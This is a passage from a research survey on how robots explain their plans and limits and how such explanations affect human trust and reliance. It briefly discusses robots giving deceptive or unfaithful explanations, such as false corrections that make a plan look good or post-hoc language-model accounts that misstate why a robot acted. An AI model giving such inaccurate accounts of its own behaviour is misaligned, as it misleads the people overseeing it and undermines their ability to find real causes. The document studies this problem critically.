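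Neither kind of explanation is meant to help people predict what the robot can do on other tasks. A visitor who hears only about the tucked arm might well expect Fetch to drive with its torso raised, for example to look over a counter on the way. People who decide which jobs to give a robot may need more than the smallest explanation of one plan.

In tests on standard planning problems, how much the smallest complete explanation could leave out depended on the task. When the two models differed in ten facts, it contained one to three of them. In a set of delivery problems with five differences, it contained four or five. For a block-stacking task, the search for an explanation took between 2 and 19 seconds when the models had three differences, but between 48 seconds and almost two hours when they had ten.

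Chakraborti and colleagues require every correction to agree with the robot's own model. Without this rule, the program could choose false statements that made the plan look good, which they warn would amount to deception. But the rule doesn't guarantee that the robot's statements are true. If its model wrongly shows a corridor as blocked, the robot will contradict a listener who knows that the corridor is clear.

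### Whether people explain this way

In a later study, also called *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues tested the idea in a mock search-and-rescue mission. A robot inside a building knows where rubble has blocked passages and where new ones have opened, while its commander outside has a map from before the disaster.

In the first part, 22 people played the robot. Each had to convince a teammate that 12 planned routes were correct and as short as possible, by marking changes on the teammate's map. The 12 people given no other instruction mostly marked every difference between the maps, including those irrelevant to the route. The other 10 had to use as little information as possible, and most of their explanations matched the smallest complete explanations.

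The result only partly supports the theory. Chakraborti and colleagues had expected participants to leave out irrelevant details without being told to, but the participants didn't. This may be because the maps had few differences and nobody was in a hurry. The study also couldn't establish that people naturally explain plans by correcting each other's models, because participants saw how to mark up a map before they began.

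Participants' unprompted choices are more revealing. Some wrote notes comparing the planned route with the one the teammate would probably expect, or comparing the costs of the two. Some left out facts that the teammate could infer once the robot had completed the route. For example, if the robot has driven down a corridor, the teammate can infer that the corridor was clear.

In the second part, 27 people played the commander and judged whether the robot's routes were the best available. They earned 50 points for a correct judgment, lost 20 for a wrong one and lost 5 for each explanation they requested. Most people who asked for a complete explanation judged the route correctly. Most of those whose explanations proved only that the robot could follow the route recognised that a better one might exist. These results cover only people who asked for an explanation, so they don't show how much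 the explanations improved anyone's judgment.

The theory didn't always correctly predict when people would ask for an explanation. They asked about a third of the time when the route was already the best one on their own map. When it wasn't, they didn't ask in about 40% of cases. Not asking is the more worrying error for a robot that waits for questions, because a person who hasn't noticed that a plan is surprising won't ask about it.

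### "Why this and not that?"

The notes comparing two routes fit the common view that explanations are contrastive, which Miller's survey *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) argues for. Someone who asks why the robot went through the hall usually wants to know why it went that way instead of, say, past the kitchen, even if they don't mention the kitchen.

Model reconciliation compares the robot's plan with every alternative. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), a later account by the same research group, starts from the question "Why plan π?" and requires the plan to be the best one in the listener's corrected model. This can make the explanation longer than necessary if the listener has only one alternative in mind. For example, the robot can show that the hall is better than the route past the kitchen without correcting what the listener believes about the fire escape.

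*Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) describes a method that turns the alternative named in a question into an extra constraint and has the planner solve the task again. If someone asks why the robot didn't go past the kitchen, the planner must find a plan that does. If the original route takes four minutes and the new one takes seven, the robot can answer, "Going past the kitchen would have taken three minutes longer."

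The robot can give this answer without knowing the listener's mental model. But the answer doesn't explain why the listener expected the kitchen route to be quicker. If they don't know that a trolley is blocking part of it, the three minutes will seem wrong, and the robot will have to tell them about the trolley. If no plan satisfies the constraint, the robot has to explain why the task is impossible, using methods such as those for the locked lab.

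Contrast can also make a limit easier to understand. Someone who asks why the robot can't fetch a book today when it fetched one yesterday already knows that it can drive, find books and grasp them. The robot needs to mention only the difference, which is that yesterday's book was on a lower shelf.

### When the robot doesn't know what the listener believes

Model reconciliation in its original form assumes that the robot has a complete and accurate copy of the listener's model. This assumption is open to an obvious objection, which applies to the whole approach, because people don't give robots a list of their beliefs. The original form also assumes that the listener can work out the best plan as well as a planning program can. A failure of this second assumption may explain why some of the commanders didn't ask about surprising routes.

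Shvo, Klassen and McIlraith (2020), in *Towards the Role of Theory of Mind in Explanation*, analyse what happens when the guess is wrong. (Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs and goals to others.) They define explanation in terms of the listener's beliefs. A statement *α* explains a fact *β* to a listener *i* if

[*α*]ᵢ (Bᵢ *β* ∧ ¬Bᵢ ⊥)

This means that after the listener *i* revises their beliefs to include *α*, they believe *β* and their beliefs don't contradict each other. They may have to give up an old belief.

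In their example, three housemates have a wet floor because it rained through a hole in the roof. Bob knows about the hole but slept through the rain in a windowless room. Tom noticed the rain on his way home from a trip but doesn't know about the hole. Mary therefore tells Bob that it rained and tells Tom about the hole. If she forgets that Bob knows about the hole, she tells him more than he needs. If she confuses him with Tom, she tells him only about the hole, and he still doesn't know why the floor is wet. If she assumes he already knows the floor is wet, she tells him nothing.

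A robot that is unsure what the listener knows should probably say slightly too much. An unnecessary fact wastes a few seconds, but omitting a needed one may leave the listener with a false belief about what the robot can do.

A robot can systematically choose an explanation that works for several possible listeners, which *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* calls a conformant explanation. Suppose Fetch doesn't know whether its listener has already heard that driving requires a lowered torso. If the listener hasn't, Fetch only needs to say that driving requires a tucked arm. But that statement would make the plan look unworkable to a listener who has, so Fetch should tell that listener that tucking lowers the torso. Saying both things makes the plan understandable to either listener, though it takes one extra sentence.

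Fetch could also ask, "Did you know that I have to lower my torso before I drive?" and then give only the missing fact. This question takes as long to say as the sentence it saves. Asking is more worthwhile when the listener's possible beliefs call for long and very different explanations. Using feedback takes the robot even less effort, since listeners often say "I knew that" or "What do you mean?" without being asked.

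#### Keeping a model of each user

Jakubczak, Sridharan and Mansouri, in *Non-monotonic Logical Reasoning and Theory of Mind for Transparency in HRI*, add a model of each user's beliefs to an architecture much like that of the robot that delivered the robotics book. The model has the same format as the robot's knowledge, so the program can compare the two directly.

In their example, a retired woman called Mary asks a simulated robot for her cookbook, which she keeps in a box in the kitchen. The robot finds a crossword puzzle in the box and eventually finds the cookbook in the living room. Mary asks why it went there. The robot first lists the things relevant to the question and the goal, which are the cookbook, itself and all the rooms. It then looks for beliefs about them on which it and Mary disagree. She believes the cookbook is in the kitchen, and the robot knows that it's in the living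 room. It therefore drops the bedroom from the explanation and tells her that it found the cookbook in the living room, perhaps because someone had moved it from the kitchen. (The published list of observations has the two rooms the wrong way round.)

The answer leaves out the box because neither the question nor the goal mentioned it. Yet the robot searched elsewhere because the cookbook was missing, and Mary next asks what was in the box. The filter keeps the explanation short, but here it removed something she probably wanted to hear first.

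Jakubczak and colleagues supplied Mary's beliefs to the robot in advance and left learning models of users' beliefs to future work. A robot could get some information about a user from earlier conversations. Wachowiak and colleagues describe a system in which a language model builds a profile of each user from past interactions. In their data, novices asked relatively more about simple facts, such as what the robot had done, while people experienced with robots asked more about how it makes decisions and would handle difficult situations. This suggests that a user's experience with robots is worth recording. But a robot can't tell from a profile based on experience whether a particular person knows that the lab is locked.

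#### Working backwards from the question

*Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (Besch, Mai and colleagues, 2026) describes a wheelchair-mounted robot arm for people with severe motor impairments. The robot doesn't store a model of the user. When a user asks, "Why can't you grasp the greenish cup?", the question implies that the user thinks the cup is there and that the robot can grasp it. The robot only has to find out which of these beliefs conflicts with its own records.

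A language model extracts the object and the action from the question and compares them with the robot's records in a fixed order:

1. It looks for the object among the kinds the robot knows. If the user asks about a toy pineapple and there is no entry for one, the robot says that it doesn't know the object.
2. It checks whether the action is available now. If it is, the robot replies that it can do the task after all.
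3. It looks for the object among those the robot has currently located. If a purple mug isn't among them, the robot says that it can't find the mug.
4. It looks for the action among those with an unmet precondition. If the robot can't pour because it isn't holding a bottle, it says so. If the action isn't there either, as with cutting an apple, the robot says that nobody has trained it to do this.

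These answers lead to different remedies, as do Briggs and Scheutz's reasons for refusing. The user can hand over a bottle or turn the wheelchair to give the camera a better view, but teaching the robot to cut apples requires an expert.

The user can also correct the robot, which the original form of model reconciliation doesn't allow. If the robot says it can't put something in the microwave because the door is closed, the user can reply that the door is open, and the program changes its record. If the camera has missed a mug, the robot suggests how to move the wheelchair. If that fails, the user steers the robot's hand to the mug, and the program adds the mug at that position.

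Besch and colleagues tested the robot's explanations and recovery suggestions on 40 recorded situations, three times each. The robot explained missing objects correctly every time and unmet preconditions 78.8% of the time. Its recovery suggestions were correct 78.1% of the time. A vision-language model given the same images but not the robot's records did considerably worse, which supports Wachowiak and colleagues' warning about language models that answer without logs.

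Many of the mistakes came from the names in the robot's records. The kitchen cabinet was labeled with its product name, "ikea_bagganas", which the language model sometimes misread as an IKEA bag. Adding a short dictionary of unusual names raised the accuracy for unmet preconditions to 92.4%. A record that the program can process correctly may still lead to a wrong explanation when a language model puts it into words.

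No users took part in the evaluation. Letting users overrule the robot's beliefs also has risks. If the user is mistaken about the microwave, the robot will replace a correct belief with a false one and may push a cup into a closed door. Briggs and Scheutz's robot had the same weakness when it relied on a person's promise to catch it. It would be safer for the robot to look at the door again before changing its record, at least when its camera can see the door.

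### Reasons, beliefs and purposes

Once a robot has chosen facts that the listener lacks, it must still decide what kind of reason to give. Miller's survey cites de Graaf and Malle, who study how people explain behaviour. They argue that because people attribute human-like traits to artificial agents, they will expect explanations in the terms they use for human behaviour.

People explain deliberate actions largely by the agent's reasons, meaning its goals and beliefs. Someone might say the robot went to the library because it wanted to bring a book, or because it thought the book was there. They may also explain where those reasons came from, for example that a programmer designed the robot to fetch things.

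A robot with an explicit planner can give such reasons fairly easily because it has a goal, a record of what it takes to be true, and a plan that connects them. If a trained network controls the robot directly, there may be nothing inside it that corresponds to the thought that the book was there, so the same explanation could misstate why the robot acted.

Research on driving supports the emphasis on purpose. In *People attribute purpose to autonomous vehicles when explaining their behavior* (2025), participants rated explanations that described a purpose significantly higher than counterfactual ones, which describe what would have happened in other circumstances. The best predictor of how good and how trustworthy people found an explanation was how purposeful it seemed. It made no difference whether a person or a computer was driving.

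Despite these ratings, robots sometimes need to use contrast. A person who asks why the car didn't turn left needs an answer about turning left. High ratings don't show that an explanation helped anyone predict what the car would do next.

The results may not apply to explanations of a robot's limits, because a limit isn't a deliberate action. Goals and beliefs can explain why the office robot didn't try to reach the top shelf, but its inability to reach it has a physical cause, so the listener needs to hear about the arm and the shelf. Goals and norms are the right explanation only when the robot could do the task but chooses not to, as with the book on a colleague's desk.

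### What people expect from a robot's appearance

The explanations people expect also depend slightly on what the robot looks like. In *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations*, Kopecka and Such (2025) showed each of 180 people in the UK a picture of one of three robots. These were a one-armed Toyota robot, which scores about 10 out of 100 for human-like appearance; Nao, the small humanoid from the dance example, which scores 46; and Nadine, a very lifelike robot in the form of a woman, which scores 97. Participants read about household chores the robot had done, such as watering a plant, and wrote the explanation they would expect from it.

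Kopecka and Such sorted the 1,800 answers by whether they attributed a mental capacity to the robot, such as thinking, perceiving or wanting something. For the Toyota robot, 64% did, compared with 72% for Nao and 74% for Nadine. The correlation between these attributions and human-like appearance was statistically significant but weak (0.18). The more human-like the robot, the less likely people were to expect answers that cited a user's request or a technical source of information. Mentions of sensors and scanning were most common for the Toyota robot.

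The percentages are high partly because attribution was defined broadly. "The fridge was empty" counted as attributing perception to the robot, and "to keep the plant healthy" counted as attributing a desire. Someone could write either sentence without thinking that the robot has a mind. Only four answers mentioned feelings, and only two mentioned an alternative the robot had rejected. The latter is weak evidence against Miller's view that explanations are contrastive, because the question was only why the robot had done the chore.

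The differences between the robots are also uncertain. The study used only one robot at each level of human-likeness, so something else may have affected the answers. The analysis also did not correct for the many correlations it tested. Kopecka and Such call the study exploratory and point out that the explanation people expect may not be the one they prefer or find most useful.

One study suggests that a robot could use less human-like explanations when people are likely to overestimate its abilities, particularly if it looks human. If Nadine, a robot with a human face, failed to find a cup, people would probably expect her to say "I didn't see it", which might suggest that she sees as well as they do. "My camera didn't detect it" is more accurate and might prompt someone to check the lighting. Nobody in the study heard a robot explain anything, so it is unclear whether the technical version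 would correct people's expectations or just sound odd coming from a robot that looks human.

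## What happens to people when robots state their limits

Suppose the office robot tells a colleague that it often drops glossy books. The colleague may like it better for its honesty, trust it more or less, change which errands they give it, or end up with more of the books they wanted. A statement can have any one of these effects without the others. Most studies measure liking and trust, because these need only a questionnaire. Researchers have to watch what people do with the robot to measure reliance, and they need a task the robot can fail if they want to measure success.

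### When more trust is a loss

Suppose the robot succeeds nine times in ten when it fetches a book from the low shelf, but only four times in ten when the book is on a crowded shelf. Each success saves the colleague 10 minutes and each failure costs them 20. With ten errands of each kind, the result depends on which ones the colleague hands over:

| Errands given to the robot | Time saved |
|---|---|
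| Half of each kind | −5 minutes |
| All of them | −10 minutes |
| Only those to the low shelf | 70 minutes |

If a robot's charming explanation persuades a colleague to hand over every errand instead of half, the colleague trusts the robot more but loses twice as much time. To benefit from the robot, the colleague has to be able to tell which errands it can do and which it can't.

Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, distinguish trust, a person's attitude, from trustworthiness, a property of the robot in a particular setting. Besides calibration, they judge trust by two standards from Lee and See's work on automation. *Resolution* is whether trust differs between levels of capability. A person with poor resolution trusts a robot equally whether it succeeds at grasping objects 60% or 90% of the time. *Specificity* is whether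 trust applies to the right function at the right moment. A person with poor specificity assumes that a robot that grasps objects reliably will also hand them over safely.

The colleague in the example needs resolution. Most of the studies below used questionnaires about the robot's overall reliability, which cannot measure resolution.

### A waiter that warns its guests

Reimann, Hindriks and colleagues (2025), in *What Can You Say to a Robot?*, recruited 120 people to visit a mock restaurant, where a humanoid robot seated them and took their order. They analysed the data from 113. Each person had three conversations with one version of the robot:

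- **Statement in advance:** the robot said that it would seat the guest and take the order, that it might misunderstand, and that the guest should then repeat the information. It added that it worked best if they kept to the flow of the conversation.
- **Statement after problems:** when the robot detected a misunderstanding, it told the guest what it had understood and what it had expected to hear.
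- **No statement:** the robot apologised and carried on.

These are the average ratings after the first conversation:

| Rating | No statement | After problems | In advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment (1–5) | 3.34 | 3.49 | 3.93 |
| Willingness to use the robot again (1–5) | 3.48 | 3.69 | 4.00 |
| Ease of use (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.88 | 3.87 |
| Trust in performance (1–7) | 4.59 | 4.74 | 4.83 |

The advance statement significantly raised enjoyment and willingness to use the robot again compared with no statement, but not ease of use or trust. It was not rated significantly better than statements made after problems, so the ratings provide little evidence that timing matters.

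Two of the F values Reimann and colleagues report look wrong. (F compares the difference between groups with the variation within them.) For willingness to use the robot again, they give F = 1.48 with p below .05. With 40 and 37 people in the two groups, an F of 1.48 would mean a p of about .23, which is not significant. But the published averages and standard deviations give an F of about 5.3 and a p of about .02, so the difference is probably real and the printed F a mistake. For enjoyment, the printed F is 5.15 but the averages imply about 10. Both values are significant.

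The guests' behavior is more informative than the ratings. In the first conversation, guests who heard the advance statement used an average of 4.6 words per turn, compared with 3.9 for guests who heard no statement. In ten randomly chosen conversations from each group, the researchers counted how often the robot missed the start of a sentence because the guest spoke too early. This happened eight times with no statement, twice with statements after problems, and never with the advance statement. When the robot failed to hear them, guests who had heard the advance statement repeated themselves, often with visible frustration, while guests who had heard no statement looked confused and waited.

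The statements may also have helped guests get their food. Among the five lowest-rated conversations in each group, the guest got the complete order in four with the advance statement, five with statements after problems, and two with no statements. These samples are tiny and include only the conversations people liked least.

The groups also differed in experience. Only 3 of the 37 people who heard the advance statement were completely unfamiliar with social robots, compared with 11 of the 40 who heard no statement. Some of the longer sentences may therefore have come from people who already knew how to talk to a robot. The statement was the same whatever the guest wanted, so guests could learn from it how to speak to the robot but not which requests the robot would get wrong.

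When the robot made statements after problems, it could explain only the problems it detected, so it gave no explanation when it heard nothing. It also drew attention to harmless errors. When one guest asked it to be quick, the speech recogniser added the words "find 500", and the robot asked the guest what that meant.

### Confidence reports and who does the driving

Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022) measured reliance directly in *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*. In their online study, 155 people guided a simulated robot across a grid. Participants could steer the robot or let it drive itself, and could switch at any time. The map showed only the area near the robot and the parts it had already explored. Driving into a crater ended the task, and debris pushed the robot off course when it was driving itself.

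Bonus pay gave people a reason to rely on the robot only when it was likely to succeed. They started each task with 5 points and lost all 5 for a failure, 3 for giving up, and 0.1 for each move made by hand. Steering by hand for 20 moves lost them 2 points, so it was worth doing when the robot was likely to crash.

Before some of the tasks, the robot reported its confidence on a scale from "very bad" to "very good". For one group, the report came from 100 simulated runs, scored with the outcome measure from Factorized Machine Self-Confidence. For the other group, the program picked the report at random. Some participants in each group had a robot that drove well, and others had one that chose at random about half the time.

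Participants failed significantly less often with the simulation-based reports than with no report, but the effect was probably small. Conlon and colleagues give an effect size of 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, but their test statistic and number of tasks imply about 0.15. Their test also treats all tasks as independent, although each person did several, which makes the result look more certain than it is. People gave up more often when they had a report, so they avoided some crashes by giving up rather than by completing the task. Giving up may still have been sensible, since the penalty was smaller than for crashing.

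The reports hardly changed trust. Ratings of the robot's capability and reliability rose slightly, but neither rise was significant. How well the robot drove made a much larger difference, about one standard deviation. If the researchers had relied on the trust questionnaire alone, they would have concluded that the reports had no effect.

To measure who was in control, they calculated

control proportion = (robot's moves − person's moves) / (all moves)

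which runs from −1, when the person makes every move, to 1, when the robot does. If the robot makes 30 moves and the person 10, the result is 0.5. People steered more themselves when the report was "bad" or "very bad" than when it was "good" or "very good". This is the change in behaviour that a useful report should cause.

However, people tended to follow the reports whether or not they were accurate. A robot that wrongly reported good confidence could lead people to let it drive when they should have steered. Conlon and colleagues also did not test whether accurate reports led to fewer failures than random ones. Any report might make people more careful, so it's unclear how much of the benefit came from accuracy. Even the reports meant to be accurate may sometimes have been wrong. As the paper describes the calculation, a robot that drove badly still simulated the driving it was supposed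 to do, so it would have overestimated its chances.

### Admitting a failure

Much more of the research is about what a robot should say after something goes wrong. In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026) had 54 people solve six tangram puzzles by taking turns with a one-armed robot to place the pieces. They programmed the robot to fail in three of the puzzles. It froze for 15 seconds while holding a piece, put a triangle where a parallelogram belonged, or failed to close its gripper and made the placing movement without a piece.

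The robot then responded in one of three ways. It could carry on without saying anything. It could say that something might have gone wrong, apologise, and ask the person to fix anything that needed fixing. Or it could name the fault, apologise, and, if it had misplaced or missed a piece, correct the mistake itself.

The average trust rating fell from 6.66 out of 7 after the first puzzle, in which nothing went wrong, to 5.69 after the first failure. When the robot had misplaced or missed a piece, people trusted it significantly more if it spoke up than if it stayed silent. The vague admission maintained trust about as well as the full diagnosis with a repair. When the robot froze, its response made no significant difference to trust, perhaps because many people took the pause for processing time and there was nothing to fix.

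The robot's silence also made people doubt themselves. One participant was "very lost and unsure whether to help or not", and another thought they had misread the puzzle after the robot misplaced a piece. These comments suggest that even a vague admission helps, because people then know that the mistake is the robot's and that they may step in.

The trust ratings can't show which part of the robot's response helped, because each response combined an admission with an apology and either a repair or a request for help. The researchers had also told everyone beforehand that the robot might make small errors and could detect some of them, which may have led people to judge its silence more harshly.

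Tabatabaei and colleagues draw two further conclusions that their data support less well. They suggest that trust falls more steeply when a severe failure follows a mild one, but their test of that interaction was not significant (p = .19). They also say that admitting to a freeze reduced trust, but those differences were not significant either.

Thierauf, Law and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Competent Robot Apprentices*, separated a bare admission from a reason. They showed 20 people online videos of a robot with a jammed gripper that someone had told to pick up a parts caddy. The trust ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, were:

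| What the robot did | Average trust |
|---|---|
| Failed and said nothing | 2.33 |
| Failed and said that it could not pick up the caddy | 2.73 |
| Failed and said that its gripper was jammed | 3.82 |
| Said beforehand that it couldn't pick things up, and scooped up the caddy when told to | 4.01 |
| Said beforehand that it couldn't, and scooped up the caddy unprompted | 4.53 |

An admission without a reason was not significantly better than silence, but giving the reason was significantly better than both. The two robots that spoke beforehand also completed the task, so their higher ratings may have little to do with what they said.

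The trust rating for the robot that said its gripper was jammed is hard to interpret because a single score combines trust in the robot to report problems with trust in it to pick things up. Participants had already watched a researcher fit a bracket that stopped the gripper from closing, so the explanation showed them only that the robot had detected the fault. It would be reasonable to trust the robot more to report problems after that, but not to pick things up, since its gripper was still jammed. The same is true of the extra trust people placed in the robot arm that mimed the lift it could not complete.

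### Naming the failed step or the cause

In *Reactive or Proactive?*, LeMasurier, Gautam and colleagues (2024) also tested whether people understood what had gone wrong. They showed 186 people videos of a robot that had to take a screw from a bin and put it in a caddy. An experimenter made the robot fail by leaving the bin empty, moving the bin, or placing the caddy out of reach. Each person saw all three failures, each with a different kind of explanation.

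In the simplest version, the robot said only that it could not complete its task. In the reactive version, it waited until an action failed and then named that action, saying for instance that it could not pick up a screw because it could not detect one. In the proactive version, the program kept checking the assumptions behind each action, such as whether the caddy was within reach. When one proved false, the robot named it and said what it would be unable to do as a result.

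The share of people who then picked the right cause from a list was:

| Failure | No reason | Failed action, afterwards | Broken assumption, beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bin empty | 24% | 38% | 63% |
| Bin moved | 59% | 57% | 73% |
| Caddy out of reach | 33% | 39% | 81% |

The proactive version also had the highest trust rating, at 4.47 out of 7, compared with 4.08 for the reactive version and 3.66 for the version that gave no reason. Of the 186 people, 127 preferred the proactive explanation.

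LeMasurier and colleagues present this as a comparison of early and late explanations, but only the early ones gave the underlying cause. People who heard that the caddy was too far away would probably have understood the problem just as well if the robot had told them afterwards. To separate timing from content, researchers would need one robot that names the cause after failing and another that warns people early without giving the cause.

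An early warning lets someone act before the failure, an advantage this study didn't measure. These warnings came while the robot was already working, so they might let a person push the caddy closer, but they came too late to help anyone decide whether to give the robot the job.

### Explanations that point the wrong way

The reactive robot's explanation of the empty bin was true but misled people. After hearing it, 52% concluded that the robot could not detect the screws in the bin, when the bin had no screws. Only 5% of those who heard no reason made that mistake. In a factory, people who made it might have cleaned the camera or adjusted the lights instead of refilling the bin.

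People were also more confident after hearing such explanations. Across the three failures, their average confidence in the cause they had picked was 5.7 out of 7 with the reactive robot and 5.2 when the robot gave no reason. For the moved bin, however, they were no more likely to pick the right cause.

Pramanick, Raggioli and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of Incoherence in Multimodal Explanations of Robot Failures*, tested explanations that contradict themselves. They showed 74 people videos of a humanoid robot failing at household tasks. The robot then explained the failure in speech, with a picture of what it had detected and a written list of the steps in its plan. In one contradictory version, the robot said it could not find the television, but the picture showed a box around the television.

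Contradictions between the parts of an explanation significantly affected how correct and sufficient people thought it was. The results are preliminary, and the published breakdown of people's answers is inconsistent with the overall test, so it's unclear how many people noticed a contradiction. Anyone who did could notice it only by comparing the picture with the speech. If a robot gives a single explanation that is false but consistent, people have nothing to compare it with, and the random confidence reports suggest that they would act on it.

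A well-liked explanation may also reveal little about what makes a robot succeed. *A tale of two explanations* (Edmonds, Gao and colleagues, 2019) describes a robot that opened medicine bottles with safety caps. It learned from 64 human demonstrations, recorded with a glove that measured the forces of the hand. One part of its program planned the sequence of actions, such as grasp, push and twist. Another predicted the next action from the forces on the gripper. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *A New Study Finds People Prefer Robots That Explain Themselves*, the robot did better with both parts than with either alone.

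Edmonds and colleagues had participants watch the robot with different explanations and rate their trust in it. Live displays of the robot's internal decisions raised trust more than a written summary of its key actions. But the explanations that raised trust most did not necessarily come from the parts of the program that contributed most to performance. A designer who chose the display with the highest trust ratings could therefore show users a part of the program that contributes little to opening the bottle. Participants also predicted the robot's actions in new runs without any explanation. This is a better test than a trust rating because it can show whether people learned something about the robot.

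### Following a robot that has already failed

The best-known evidence of overtrust comes from an experiment in which the robot gave no explanations. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) had a guide robot lead people to a meeting room and then staged a fire. All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot's directions, although half had just seen it perform badly.

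Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* describes a project with 42 volunteers, in which a robot controlled by a hidden researcher led people to a meeting room. It took some of them into the wrong room first and drove around in circles. Artificial smoke then filled the hallway and set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, the robot was pointing to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway they had entered through. With several volunteers, the robot had stopped on the way to the meeting room and an experimenter had said it was broken, but people still followed it. Some even obeyed when it directed them to a dark room blocked by furniture.

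Robinette and colleagues concluded that robots in dangerous settings must either work perfectly or "clearly indicate when they are malfunctioning", as quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* Their results give some reason to doubt that a clear indication is enough. The experimenter clearly announced that the robot had broken down, but people still followed it minutes later, perhaps because they assumed someone had repaired it. A warning might work better if the robot gave it together with the directions, but the experiment didn't test that.

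Other explanations are possible. The researchers suspect that, under time pressure, people treated the robot as an authority. Some volunteers may also have guessed that a university would not put them in real danger. In earlier simulations without a realistic emergency, people did not trust a robot that had made mistakes, so results from calm settings may not predict what people do in a crisis. Alan Wagner, one of the researchers, reports in the abstract for a University of Notre Dame talk, *Understanding Human-Robot Trust During Emergencies* (2024), that people still tend to rely on robots in evacuations when they shouldn't.

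In ordinary surroundings, too, people's behaviour towards a robot may not match their ratings of it. Pagliarani and colleagues cite an experiment in which people rated a visibly faulty home robot as less reliable and less trustworthy but still complied with its requests, including some that were irreversible or invaded someone's privacy. Lower ratings therefore don't necessarily mean that people will be more careful.

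### What short experiments miss

In most of these studies, researchers scripted the failures. Scripting gives every participant the same experience, but it also makes failures safe, easy to see and far more frequent than they would be in a robot good enough to sell. The explanations are also usually true, because the researchers who wrote them caused the faults. The restaurant study is an exception. Its robot's speech recognition failed on its own, so the researchers could not control how many failures each group saw. In their sample of conversations, the robot that spoke up after problems had seven serious misunderstandings, and the one that made no statements had three.

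Many studies use videos because they are cheap and reach more people. In *Human Perception of Robot Failure and Explanation During a Pick-and-Place Task*, Ngo, Carter and Steinfeld (2024) had 24 people watch a robot in person while it failed in four ways and explained itself in four ways. Their results were consistent with an earlier online study, which makes it more plausible that video ratings carry over to a robot in the same room. The results can't show that reliance carries over too, because a person watching a video has nothing to entrust to the robot.

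Short sessions are a more serious limitation. Rosenthal and Carter (2020), in *Impact of explanation on trust of a novel mobile robot*, had people supervise a robot while doing a second task, so that their behaviour would show how much they trusted it. An explanation of the robot's behaviour affected trust at first, but after several trials people who had heard it trusted the robot as much as people who hadn't. If that is typical, a study that ends after one trial will overestimate the effect of an explanation. Participants' survey answers also did not reflect the changes in their trust, which is another reason to prefer behavioural measures to questionnaires.

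Field studies are rare. Love, Bermejo and colleagues, in *When to Explain*, brought a wheeled robot into the homes of eight people whose average age was 82. It fetched objects such as a cup, and the researchers made it fail at grasping in one trial and at navigation in another. Before one trial, it warned that it might not find the object, might find its way blocked or might struggle to pick the object up.

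At home, most people wanted the robot to be quick and say little. One told the researchers, "Just let it go for the bottle and don't overwhelm me any further." But after a failure, they wanted to know the cause so they could help, for example by moving an obstacle. They were not very interested in how the robot made its decisions. Several would rather have told it where to look, since they knew where they kept their things.

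Six of the eight participants later joined one of two group discussions, where some of these preferences changed. One group now liked longer explanations because the talking felt like company. The other wanted explanations to be as short as possible or absent, even after failures. One participant who had asked at home to hear about obstacles complained in the group about having to wait for a robot's explanations. Love and colleagues conclude that people form such preferences in context rather than in advance. A study of eight people is only suggestive, but it is a reason not to design a robot around the preferences people state after a single video.

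If a robot explains itself only on request, people may miss explanations they need. In the model-reconciliation study with the mock rescue mission, people often failed to ask about routes that should have surprised them. A short warning about a limit that matters to the task is probably worth the interruption, at least until the person has learned the limit.

### A first session that shows the limits

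Pagliarani and colleagues propose a different approach, capability onboarding, a structured first session in which people experience what a robot can and cannot do before they use it unsupervised. People who trust the robot too much would see the conditions in which it may fail, and people who trust it too little would see it succeed. At present this learning is mostly left to chance. Drivers of partly automated cars, for example, often discover the system's limits by watching it fail on their first few trips.

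Such a session with the office robot might include a book on the low shelf, one on the top shelf and a glossy one. Before each attempt, the new colleague would predict whether the robot would succeed. The predictions would show which limits the colleague had not understood, and the robot could spend the rest of the session on those.

Pagliarani and colleagues suggest measuring the gap between what users think a robot can do and what tests show it can do. They would report overestimates and underestimates separately, because people who overestimate a robot may get hurt, while those who underestimate it leave it idle. They would also record how often people intervene, override the robot or avoid it unnecessarily, since people's stated beliefs may not match their behaviour.

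The proposal has not yet been tested, and the existing evidence is mixed. In the grid experiment, the robot's driving affected trust far more than its reports did, which suggests that people learn more from watching a robot than from listening to it. But half the people in the main evacuation experiment had watched the guide robot fail minutes before the alarm, which is close to an onboarding session, and they still followed it. An onboarding session would probably have to show the robot failing at the same task people will later rely on it for, and perhaps under similar pressure. Such a demonstration is easy to arrange for a bookshelf task but much harder for a fire evacuation.

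Studies of robots that change over time need more than one session. A software update may improve a robot's grasp while its users still believe what they saw on the first day, or its gripper may wear out while months without an accident make them more confident. Pagliarani and colleagues consider the most important case to be the user who has come to overtrust the robot after many routine handovers, and a single-session study can't include that user.

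## Whether a robot's explanations can support human oversight

When an office robot stops in a corridor and says "I stopped because someone was in the way", a colleague may use that explanation to decide whether to let the robot carry on. If the robot has just run into somebody, a safety officer may use its explanation to decide what to fix and who was responsible. Both uses require the explanation to be faithful, meaning that it gives the real cause of the robot's behavior. A plausible but wrong explanation can be worse than none, because people stop looking for the real cause.

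### Where the sentence comes from

A robot with an explicit planner can take its explanation from its own decision record. If it stops in a corridor, the record holds the step it was on, the precondition that the corridor be clear, and the observation that led it to judge the corridor blocked. Those same entries caused the robot to stop. The explanation can still be wrong, since the camera may have mistaken a coat stand for a person, but an engineer can check it against the record entry by entry.

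Other robots move under the control of a trained network, and a separate language model explains the movements afterwards. Suppose the language model receives the camera images and the robot's path but nothing from inside the network. If the robot stops because of a dark patch on the floor while a person is in view, the language model will probably attribute the stop to the person. It would give the same explanation if the person had been the cause, so the explanation is not evidence of why the robot stopped.

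Many recent vision-language-action models (VLAs) fall between these two designs. They first write a chain of thought, a few sentences about the scene and the next move, and then generate the movement with that text as part of the input. The text could therefore be a cause of the movement. But the network also receives the camera images, and it may work out the movement directly from them, with little use of the text.

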